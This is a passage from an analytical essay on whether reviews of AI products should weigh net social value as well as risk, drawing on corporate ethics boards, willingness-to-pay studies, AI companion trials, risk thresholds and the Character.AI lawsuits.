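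Google thus kept its test of whether a project's benefits outweigh its risks, but dropped its limits on what its AI could be used for. Outsiders could check whether Google kept its old promise on weapons by looking at its contracts, but they can't check whether its managers weighed benefits and risks properly, because the current principles don't commit Google to publishing the comparison or naming the alternative it considered.

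### Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires systems to be "fit for purpose", which Microsoft defines as providing valid solutions to the problems they are designed to solve. This is a test of efficacy rather than worth, so a cover-letter tool that writes good letters would pass.

The standard also requires staff to report "sensitive uses" to the company's Office of Responsible AI. These include systems that could affect people's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious injury, or threaten human rights. Such a review contributed to Microsoft's best-known refusal, when it turned down a Californian police force that wanted face recognition in its body cameras and patrol cars. Microsoft worried that the software would misidentify women and minorities more often, and thought such use premature, which left open a later sale.

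In 2022 Microsoft stopped giving customers open access to software designed to infer emotions from faces. It cited privacy and doubts about the science, including the lack of agreement on what emotions are (Microsoft, 2022). It made an exception for controlled uses that help disabled people, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind users. Here, purpose was a reason to keep a use that Microsoft would otherwise have ended.

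More often, the review changes a product without stopping it. Microsoft's reviewers spent over two years debating software that could copy a voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, but also help someone fake a politician's words. They approved it in 2021 on conditions that included verifying the speaker's consent. Microsoft has since used the memory feature in its Copilot assistant as a case study of how the review helps a team release a product safely. A company is more likely to publicise a product it improved than one it cancelled, so there may be refusals outsiders don't know about.

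IBM came closer to asking whether a product was needed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client wanted face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings. Euronews reports that IBM's AI ethics board declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. The board thus rejected software that had an obviously good purpose and might have worked well. CNIL similarly objected to the school gates in Nice and Marseille because badges would do.

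### Axon's Taser drone

The panels at Google, Microsoft and IBM consisted of company staff. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, tried an outside board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but Axon often listened. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says the board influenced Axon's decisions to keep face recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

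The board then spent more than a year on a proposal for a drone armed with a Taser. In the planned pilot, police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. It also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need, because it thought Axon might go ahead anyway.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, recalled begging Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). On 6 June nine of the 12 members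 resigned. Axon paused the project and said the announcement was meant to start a conversation, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

Much of the members' case was that the drone was not worth having. They wrote that it had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings, that far less harmful alternatives existed, and that constant surveillance would hurt already overpoliced communities. Making the drone more reliable would not have resolved any of these objections.

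Smith believed that the drones could save lives by stopping an attacker within seconds. Axon later estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. In a January 2023 report, former board members warned that officers might use force more often if they could do it from a distance through a screen. Even if Axon's figure is right, an estimate of net social value would have to weigh the lives saved against the harm from any extra uses of force.

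Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In April 2023 the company said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. It had replaced the ethics board with a council led by one of its own executives. In September 2023 it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale.

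Axon has since moved much further into police drones. In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio and became the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). These drones fly to emergencies ahead of officers, and Axon says they have cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65% (Roebuck, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*, 2026). No Taser drone appears to have gone on sale. The board's success on face recognition has lasted less well. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

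The Axon board's vote did not stop Smith from announcing the drone. The resignations and the publicity around them probably paused its development, but members can resign only once. IBM's board could turn a client away because its members ran departments of the company. Axon's board members were freer to question the company's plans but had no power to block them.

### How often purpose is the reason

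Objections to a product's purpose seem to stop it mainly when the person objecting can also block it, as the agency director and IBM's board could. The Brooklyn tenants had some of this power too, because their landlord needed approval from a state housing agency. People without such power usually need publicity, and then it is hard to tell whether the owner was persuaded by their argument or gave in because of the embarrassment.

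The public record may understate how much purpose matters because, as with impact assessments, it misses projects that people drop early or never propose. Chappidi and Singh found that organisations document abandoned projects poorly even internally. But the five survey respondents who thought a project should have been dropped didn't cite ethical concerns, so the survey gives no sign that many moral objections were ignored.

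Nearly all the objections to a product's purpose were that it would do harm. Usually only the market stops harmless products that do too little good. Two of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey were dropped partly because clients or customers didn't want the system. But the market is unlikely to stop cover-letter tools, because job applicants want them and the employers they disadvantage aren't the customers.

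## Can the net social value of an AI product be measured?

The net social value of an AI product can be measured in part. Economists can estimate how much people value a product they already use, and sometimes how much better or worse off they would be if nobody had it. These estimates can conflict, since people may value a product they use and still be better off if nobody had it. No one seems to have produced a complete estimate for an AI product yet, and many of the most important effects can't be observed until a product is widely used.

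### Cost-benefit analysis and willingness to pay

In a cost-benefit analysis, an economist works out whom a project would affect, predicts how it would change their lives compared with the alternative, puts a money value on each change and adds them up. Later effects usually count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $100 in ten years counts as about $74 today.

The money values often come from willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give for something. Someone who would pay up to $15 a month for an app that costs $5 gains $10 a month, which economists call consumer surplus. When people already have a product, researchers often measure willingness to accept instead, which is the smallest payment people would take to give it up. Willingness to accept is usually larger, so the estimated value depends on which measure researchers use.

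Sales figures are a poor measure of chatbots' value because most people use them for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the economists estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to do so. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. They put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at only about $14 billion.

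The typical user values chatbots much less than the average suggests. Half of users would give them up for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents turned down even $500. That 12% would account for nearly half of the average, and the economists capped their valuations at $500, so the true total could be higher. But nobody in the survey had to give up anything or received any money, and people don't always do what they say they would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is not a full welfare analysis, since it leaves out the companies' profits and effects on other people.

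People can also be wrong about what is good for them. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), people demand substantial sums to give up social media, yet those who stop using Facebook end up better off in several ways. An economist who relied only on those sums would count Facebook as a large benefit to its users.

### Paying to leave together

Even people who judge their own interests perfectly may use a product they wish did not exist, because everyone else uses it and being the only one without it would be worse. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth call this a collective trap, or product market trap, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They tested for it in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, one group for TikTok and another for Instagram.

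The students answered three questions about deactivating their accounts for four weeks. They first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate while everyone else stayed. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had also offered to pay all the other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they said whether they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students, including themselves, deactivate. Real money depended on the answers, under rules that made it in each student's interest to be honest.

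| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| User leaves after others are asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves together, users' answers | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves together, with non-users' answers included | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user, but it was worth −$24 when compared with a campus without it. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of TikTok non-users and 56% of Instagram non-users would also have paid for this.

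The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps to check whether the students simply disliked technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. Fear of being left out is rarely a reason to use navigation apps. Students placed a large positive value on these apps even when everyone would lose them, and only 5% preferred a world without them.

The researchers also asked participants directly whether they would prefer a world without each platform. Among all participants, 57% would have preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. Among users, the shares were 33% for TikTok and 57% for Instagram. This is odd because the payments had made TikTok look worse than Instagram among users. Bursztyn and colleagues say that the two measures are closely correlated across individuals, but the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any one percentage.

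There are other reasons for caution. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who dislike a platform may be more likely to agree. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Bursztyn and colleagues think this makes their results conservative, since students who thought it more likely were willing to pay more. But someone might pay for the novelty of a month off with classmates without wanting Instagram to vanish for good. The figures also leave out the platforms' profits and the incomes of people who make videos. Finally, some of the researchers have a financial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages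 groups to take time away from social media together.

Before the study, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) had raised a more basic objection in *From my WhatsApp*. He argued that if social media made young people so miserable, they should be able to form small "pods" who used it less and spent time together. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later told him, in an exchange quoted in Read's *Why do we use social media?*, that students say they can't quit because everyone else is on the platforms. The experiment suggests that pod members would also be tempted to go back, because asking a TikTok user's fellow students to leave reduced the payment the user needed to quit only from $55 to $39. But it also suggests that fear of missing out on classmates is not the only thing that keeps people on TikTok. Among surveyed users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram named that fear as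 their main reason for staying, but only 40% on TikTok did.

### A worked example

Suppose an app has 10 million users, and each is $5 better off using it, given that the others do. If a researcher asked each user how much they would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stayed, the researcher would find a total benefit of $50 million.

Now compare this with a world without the app. Suppose the app's existence leaves each user $3 worse off, even after counting everything they get from using it, and leaves each of 20 million non-users $1 worse off:

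users: 10 million × −$3 = −$30 million

non-users: 20 million × −$1 = −$20 million

total: −$50 million

The $3 loss already includes the $5 gain, so offsetting the $50 million loss with the $50 million gain to get zero would count the gain twice. A user who quit alone would be $8 worse off than in a world without the app, while a user who stays is only $3 worse off, so staying is sensible. If the company made a profit of $20 million and nobody else was affected, the app's net social value would be −$30 million.

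The company could make the app look more valuable without improving it. Suppose it hid more posts from people without accounts, so that quitting alone cost $10 instead of $8. Each user would have to be paid $7 to quit, and the measured benefit would rise to $70 million although no user was better off. Among real platforms, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads.

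### Do AI products create traps?

The $172 billion estimate for chatbots has the same weakness as the $50 million in the example. Respondents imagined giving up chatbots while everyone else kept them. For someone whose colleagues or classmates all use AI, part of the $124.50 may be compensation for falling behind them.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the social media study, looked for this pattern in education. The researchers asked American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents gave separate answers for situations in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. One participant in 100 could actually receive the subscription or a cash bonus, depending on their answers. As use by other teenagers rose from 20%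 to 80%, the average amount parents would pay rose by about $11, or over 60%.

The researchers also told half of the parents about an experiment in which students who had used a chatbot without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a test taken without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on quantitative skills. They were still willing to pay about as much as before, but 57% said they would prefer that no student could use AI tools, compared with 44% of the parents who had heard only about AI's benefits.

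In follow-up experiments, parents' support for a ban hardly changed when more teenagers used AI. This suggests that parents didn't take other families' use as a sign that the product was good, since that should have made them less keen on a ban. When parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI explained why, the most common reason, given by about a fifth, was that children who don't use it fall behind.

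This seems to be the closest anyone has come to applying the method to AI, but it omits the most important step, which is to ask parents what they would pay for a ban. They answered only yes or no, so the result suggests a trap without measuring how bad it is. A majority supported a ban only after reading about one discouraging experiment. That experiment also tested a chatbot designed to help students solve problems without giving them the answers, and that version did little or no lasting harm. Parents who dislike unrestricted chatbots might welcome an AI tutor like that.

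In theory, a trap can also arise without rivalry between users. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models people who choose between an AI system and an online forum that becomes less useful as people leave it. In the model, a company that trains its system to maximise revenue can leave users worse off than if they had only the forum.

Effects on other people can also be good, in which case willingness to pay understates the product's social value. In an experiment with 243 people, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let participants negotiate with help from AI. They strongly preferred an AI that gave advice, so a company that followed its customers' preferences would have sold them that. But groups gained the most when the AI negotiated on its users' behalf, which also benefited people who had no AI.

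### Trials of AI companions

Companies sell AI companions as a remedy for loneliness, while critics worry that they make people lonelier. Researchers can test their effect on loneliness by giving a chatbot to some people and not to others, or by giving people different chatbots.

The best-known trial came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal conversations or conversations on any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

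The type of chatbot made only a modest difference. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier by the end than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent. Voice seemed better than text at first, though the advantage faded among people who used it heavily. The most widely reported result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot did worse on all four measures. But participants chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have used it more. And because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

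Some trials have compared using an AI companion with doing something else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion Replika or playing word games, and found no significant difference between the groups' social lives. Talking to a companion may well relieve loneliness for a short time without changing a person's social life.

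Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran larger trials, with 3,532 participants, and varied how strongly an AI system tried to form a relationship with its user. A month of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health, although some showed signs of continuing to want the AI. If people keep wanting a companion that doesn't benefit them, their willingness to pay for it is a poor measure of its value.

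None of these trials can measure the effect of companions on society. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) explains why, using a similar dispute about teenagers and social media. Most social media trials ask people to quit for a few weeks while their friends keep using it, but critics are worried about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined and stayed for years. Mass use can affect even those who abstain, because it changes how their friends behave and how institutions work. So mass adoption could have large effects even if the trials find small ones, though the trials don't show that it does.

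Companion trials can also miss effects on people who don't use companions. A teenager who never uses one may still find that friends are less interested in going out. A health service might cut back on counsellors because chatbots are cheaper. A trial that gives companions to a few hundred scattered adults won't detect either effect. Researchers could detect more by randomising whole groups, for example by comparing schools where students had access to companions with schools where they didn't. Felton suggests such trials for widespread access to generative AI.

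Trials can also easily miss rare harms, such as those alleged in lawsuits against companion companies. If a companion contributed to one suicide per 100,000 users, a trial with 981 people would have about a 1% chance of including even one case. Results also go out of date. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that one-off experiments on online behaviour lose their value quickly because that behaviour changes so fast. The OpenAI and MIT trial used GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced.

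### Time saved is not the same as output

Researchers often measure the benefit of work tools by the time people save. This is a good measure if workers can turn a saved hour into more finished work or leisure, but sometimes the extra work piles up somewhere else.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

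Suppose a laboratory can design ten experiments a week but has equipment to run only five. With AI, its scientists design twenty. If each scientist saves seven hours a week and an hour is worth $60, a simple estimate of the benefit is $420 per scientist per week. Yet the laboratory still runs only five experiments. It may gain something by choosing the best five from twenty instead of from ten, but the $420 doesn't measure that gain. The laboratory could even end up worse off if its scientists use AI to pick safer questions, as some in the survey reported doing.

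The bottleneck is tighter in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a computer can check many proofs, so faster reasoning can quickly produce more results, whereas a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Laboratories can also buy equipment or hire technicians once they identify the delay. Time saved today may therefore understate the eventual benefit, but a survey can't measure by how much.

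The survey came mostly from Google, which sells AI to scientists, and the scientists estimated their own savings. Neither makes the backlog less believable, since Google had little reason to exaggerate it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, makes a similar point about bottlenecks. It found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. In its survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they could finish research tasks faster. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and their forecast assumes that faster tasks will lead to faster discovery.

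### What is hard to put into the sum

Any figure depends on what the product is compared with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about losing every chatbot at once. If they had asked each person about losing only their favourite, the answers would probably have been much lower, because people could have switched to another. The $172 billion is an estimate for the whole category, so a company can't multiply it by its market share to get the net social value of its own product.

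General-purpose products are hard to value even after launch. The same survey found that 83% of users sought information with chatbots and 54% used them for writing, but a single payment can't show which uses benefit other people. An economist could value each use separately and add up the values, but a rare use might then determine the result. Suppose all but one of every million conversations are worth 10 cents each, or about $100,000 altogether. The million conversations would do more harm than good if the remaining one did more than $100,000 of damage. *Impact Matters!* argues that AI's environmental benefits and burdens can hardly be offset against each other worldwide and that auditors should examine them case by case.

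Some harms have no market price, but economists can often infer one. If each of 10,000 people would pay $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Such estimates work best when people understand the risk. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) tested this with 610 people, who could use AI personalisation on a simulated shopping site at some risk of a privacy leak. When they knew how likely a leak was, about half chose the AI, and the researchers detected no dislike of the leak beyond the money at stake. When the likelihood was uncertain, as it is for most new AI products, people avoided the AI. An analyst could therefore infer either a substantial price or almost none for the same kind of leak, depending on how the question described the risk.

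Willingness to pay also gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose a product is worth $100 to one rich person and costs ten poor people $8 each. The unweighted total is $100 − $80 = $20. If an analyst decides that a dollar matters twice as much to the poor people, the total becomes $100 − $160 = −$60. Economists can argue for particular weights, but no experiment can settle how much priority the poor should get. An analyst can publish both totals so that readers can see whether the weights change the conclusion.

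### Which products can be judged before launch?

Researchers can use a trial to judge a product reasonably well before launch if it has one main purpose, its effects appear within weeks or months, and most of them fall on the participants. Medical-scan software and AI tutors are good candidates, provided that the trial of a tutor lasts long enough to test what pupils can do without it. The answer won't be exact, but it may not need to be. If the tutor teaches pupils less than cheaper software does, a school can decide not to buy it without calculating the value of an education.

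An ordinary trial isn't enough when the main worry is the effect of wide use, but a company could launch the product in some towns or schools before others and compare the results. This would suit homework tools and AI companions, as long as the groups were fairly separate and the company was willing to withdraw the product if the results were bad. It would miss effects that take years to appear or that spread across a whole country.

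Some effects of wide use can be predicted before launch. An economist could have run a simulation like Galdin and Silbert's before anyone sold a cover-letter tool. But the economist would have needed the platform's records and would have had to suspect that the harm would come from employers losing information.

For general models, social platforms and anything that people may use for years, most of the judgement has to come later. Forecasts based on early users can be badly wrong. In a small survey in December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median user would give up chatbots for a month for 52 cents. By March 2026, the figure was about $11. The products had improved and people had found more uses for them. An official relying on the earlier figure would have greatly underestimated their value to users.

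Waiting makes some of a product's effects easier to measure, but it makes others harder because fewer people have experienced life without the product. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students in 2023 to value a campus without Instagram, hardly any of them could have experienced one. To judge AI companions in 2030, researchers will need to know how often teenagers saw their friends, and how lonely they were, before companions became common.

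## What is lost when a review leaves out social value?

Net social value is hard to measure, which is a reason to leave it out of a review, but society loses something when reviewers do. A reviewer who looks only at risk can approve products that do more harm than good and hold back products that would do a great deal of good. But critics also blame this omission for failures that a careful safety review, or a simple check that the product works, would have prevented.

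### A fixed threshold errs in both directions

Suppose a regulator refuses any system with a risk score above 10. It considers a cancer-screening program and a horoscope app that collects intimate details about its users.

| System | Benefit | Risk | Benefit − risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening program | 100 | 12 | 88 | Refuse |
| Horoscope app | 1 | 9 | −8 | Approve |

The regulator gets both decisions wrong. Society misses out on 88 units of good and takes on 8 units of harm.

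Subtracting risk from benefit makes sense only if both are in the same unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life. "Risk" has to mean expected harm, so that a 12% chance of losing 100 units counts as 12. Both figures must also cover the same people and be measured against the same alternative. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends that thresholds inform companies' decisions, notes that a common unit such as expected deaths lets a company treat different dangers consistently. But it calls weighing scientific advances against discrimination or disinformation "extremely challenging".

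Frontier developers seldom have a figure to compare with 10 anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 3% for defining its risk tolerance, partly because the framework left terms such as "severe harm" vague.

A company whose product exceeds a risk threshold can also usually add safeguards and try again. Suppose the developer of the screening program could cut its risk to 10 with a safeguard that reduced its benefit by 5 units. The program would then go on sale with a net value of 95 − 10 = 85, only 3 less than before. The horoscope app has already passed, so nobody would have a similar reason to change it. Approving worthless products may therefore be the more lasting mistake, at least where safeguards take away little benefit.

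There can be good reasons to refuse a risk of 12 whatever the benefit. If the 12 stands for a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the estimate could easily be too low, and many people wouldn't accept the gamble even if the estimate were right. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after building a model, that the danger is acceptable.

Regulators can allow for benefits by setting a higher risk threshold for more useful activities. Maritime regulators have estimated how much benefit outweighs one expected death, using a ratio from aviation and measuring benefit by companies' revenue. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that revenue may not reflect the value of basic scientific advances. Measuring benefit by revenue would also count every subscription to a cover-letter tool as a gain, even if the tool made hiring worse.

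A regulator could instead keep the limit of 10 and add a rule that expected benefit must exceed expected harm. The horoscope app would then fail. The rule wouldn't help the screening program, but it also wouldn't let anyone use a large promised benefit to excuse a large risk. Radiation regulators already combine a justification test with a limit on individual doses.

### Simpler tools and doing nothing

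A reviewer who finds a product's risk acceptable doesn't have to ask whether something simpler would be enough. Suppose a benefits agency could use either an AI system that prevents 8 units of fraud but does 5 units of harm to people it wrongly accuses, or a checklist that prevents 7 units of fraud and does 1 unit of harm. Both would pass a review with a harm limit of 10, although the checklist has a net benefit of 6 and the AI only 3.

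An algorithm called MIDAS wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases in Michigan as unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. If officials had first compared the algorithm with experienced caseworkers on a sample of old claims, they would probably have noticed the problem.

Buyers can make such comparisons without a regulator, and they have some reason to, since a checklist is usually cheaper. But an agency that pays for its software and isn't charged for the harm to people like Russell may still choose the AI. Existing comparisons can also be weak. One review found 81 non-randomised studies that compared image-reading AI with clinicians, and the median study used only four experts.

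Safety reviewers do consider alternatives when they compare a model's risk with that of rival models, but even this comparison can lead all companies to behave recklessly. If every company assumes that its rivals will soon release dangerous models, each can conclude that its own adds little risk.

US nuclear regulators made a more useful comparison when they looked at the risks of coal, the main alternative for generating electricity. A safety reviewer can likewise compare the risks of two products that do much the same job, because the safer one is usually better. Comparing risks isn't enough when the products differ in how much good they do.

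### Small harms to many people

Suppose an AI tool sends pointless messages to 60 million people who never chose to use it, wasting ten minutes of each person's time a year. Together they lose 10 million hours a year. Few would complain, and none would have grounds for a lawsuit.

Many thresholds don't cover a loss like this because they count deaths or large financial losses from a single event. Companies and regulators may also exclude indirect effects on purpose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that a threshold might cover harm to users but not to workers displaced by AI, since it would otherwise have to cover a huge number of cases where a model made only a marginal difference.

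Risks can also accumulate without anyone calculating the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers' frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to combine them. A regulator that limits each product's risk to 10 could approve twenty products with a risk of 9 each and accept a total risk of 180.

The regulators who license American rocket launches have dealt with a simple version of this problem. They used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. They could do this because the three dangers could be measured in the same way, whereas there is no agreed way to add deaths to a loss of public trust.

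A review may leave out harms that nobody can measure. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, cites the US nuclear regulator, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify the risk. Officials could overlook much smaller harms, such as ten wasted minutes, for the same reason.

But reviewers can't judge small, widespread harms fairly unless they also count small benefits. A spelling checker that annoys 60 million people for ten minutes a year also takes 10 million hours of their time, but it may save them many times that. If reviewers counted only the harms, they would end up condemning almost anything popular, so this loss does come from leaving out social value. Even with benefits included, some philosophers would not accept a single total, because they deny that any number of small annoyances can outweigh a death.

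### Approval as endorsement

Some critics worry that a safety review makes a bad product look respectable. In a 2018 essay, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called the effort to "solve" bias in AI a seductive diversion from asking whether anyone should build the systems at all. Capstan's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues* quotes their other questions, including "Which systems really deserve to be built?" They wanted people outside the companies to be able to stop automated systems that do too much harm to society.

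In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined seven public statements on AI ethics from groups including OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and Axon's ethics board. None offered "not building" as an alternative. The human rights advocates who drafted the Toronto Declaration came closest, writing that companies should consider not deploying a system if the risk to people's rights was too high or impossible to reduce. Greene and colleagues also argued that consulting experts can make a decision look legitimate without committing a company to anything.

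Later events only partly support them. Google's AI Principles, published just after their sample ended, did rule out some technologies until 2025. When most members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the Taser drone, they withdrew whatever respectability they had given the company.

Kaminski finds a similar tendency in law. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology, and so tries to fix the technology's problems. It can also make political choices look technical. For example, regulators who used animal studies to set limits on carcinogens in food adopted a factor of 100 to allow for the difference between animals and humans, a number based more on intuition than on science. An official who calls an AI system's residual risk "acceptable" may be making a similar political choice. But Kaminski notes that American regulators keep medicines and nuclear reactors off the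 market until they judge them safe enough, so risk regulation doesn't have to assume that people will use a product.

*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) compares AI safety with American policing. President Truman's administration promoted a right to safety partly to protect Black Americans from white mobs. Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that condemning "lawless" violence helped to legitimise lawful violence by the state. Reformers ended up improving police procedures while the prisons grew. Chen fears that people who object to mass data collection or the declining power of workers will likewise be able to demand only more audits.

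Some researchers who work on risk and bias share part of this concern. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, follow the sociologist Ulrich Beck in arguing that risk frameworks make the problems of new technology "tolerable" and help to legitimise it. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of technical methods for reducing bias, concedes that these methods can create "an illusion of incremental progress".

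None of these works measures whether a safety approval makes people think better of a product. Greene and colleagues read documents, and Chen argues by analogy. A researcher could test this by showing people the same AI companion with and without a safety certificate, and asking whether they thought officials considered it beneficial. If the certificate made people more likely to think so, a plainer label might help, such as "We checked this product's risks, not whether it is useful."

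Safety rules also prevent injuries, and Chen accepts that AI should be safe. In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm after finding that people could accidentally switch it off by waving a hand. American crash investigators have cited inadequate safety measures in fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars. A pedestrian is better off if the car has a working emergency brake, whether or not the city needs robotaxis. So even if approval does make products look respectable, that is a reason to keep the safety checks and ask more questions alongside them.

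### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues studied 283 failures of AI and other data-driven systems between 2012 and 2021. Some systems were meant to do impossible tasks, while others were badly built, broke down in use or never had the abilities their sellers claimed. New York's transport authority continued its face recognition programme after a trial with a reported 100% error rate. The MD Anderson cancer centre cancelled its work with IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without results.

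A reviewer who assumes that a product works can fail to check whether it does. Raji and colleagues report that audits of hiring software mostly check whether it selects people from protected groups at least 80% as often as others, and rarely mention whether it picks good workers. Software that chose applicants at random would usually pass such an audit.

They argue that people need to weigh costs and benefits only if a product works, because one that doesn't work doesn't deserve a place on the market. This is a convincing argument for testing efficacy, but it doesn't show that reviewers need to estimate net social value. A trial could expose the lottery without anyone estimating what good hiring is worth to society.

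The 283 cases came from the repository that Chappidi and Singh later searched, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI products fail either. AI has become far more capable since 2021, which has probably fixed some of these failures, but it won't have fixed the ones where the necessary data doesn't exist. For example, police records include only the crimes that people reported or officers noticed, so a better model trained on them may just predict police activity more accurately.

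American consumer law provides a partial check on exaggerated claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. It can also act against unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. The commission can therefore weigh benefits even when a safety reviewer did not, but it usually acts after a product is on sale.

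### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, such as friends, fictional heroes or romantic partners. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots drew him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship, posed as a real person and a licensed therapist, and failed to get him help. That December, two Texas families sued, alleging that the chatbots had encouraged self-harm and violence. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused those deaths and injuries.

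Better safeguards would have addressed some of these complaints. A company can train a chatbot to respond properly to suicidal messages, refuse sexual conversations with children and never claim to be a therapist. The Texas families asked the court to take the service offline until the company had fixed its safety defects, which suggests they thought a safer version might be acceptable.

Garcia also objected to the product itself, alleging that the company had designed its characters to seem human and keep users attached. Attachment is much of what people want from a companion, so a safeguard that reliably prevented it would leave them with a different product.

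The company's response also went beyond safeguards on what the chatbots said. It added warnings and links to crisis services, and then in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This age limit was a safeguard, but it was also a decision that under-18s should not have the main product, so the complaint about children's use was at least partly about the product itself. A reviewer might still approve a well-guarded version for adults without asking whether it does them any good, which the trials of companions have not settled.

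Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The lawsuits probably hurt the company too, but the bankruptcy is poor evidence that customers had decided companions were harmful or useless, because a product can be valuable and still cost too much to run.

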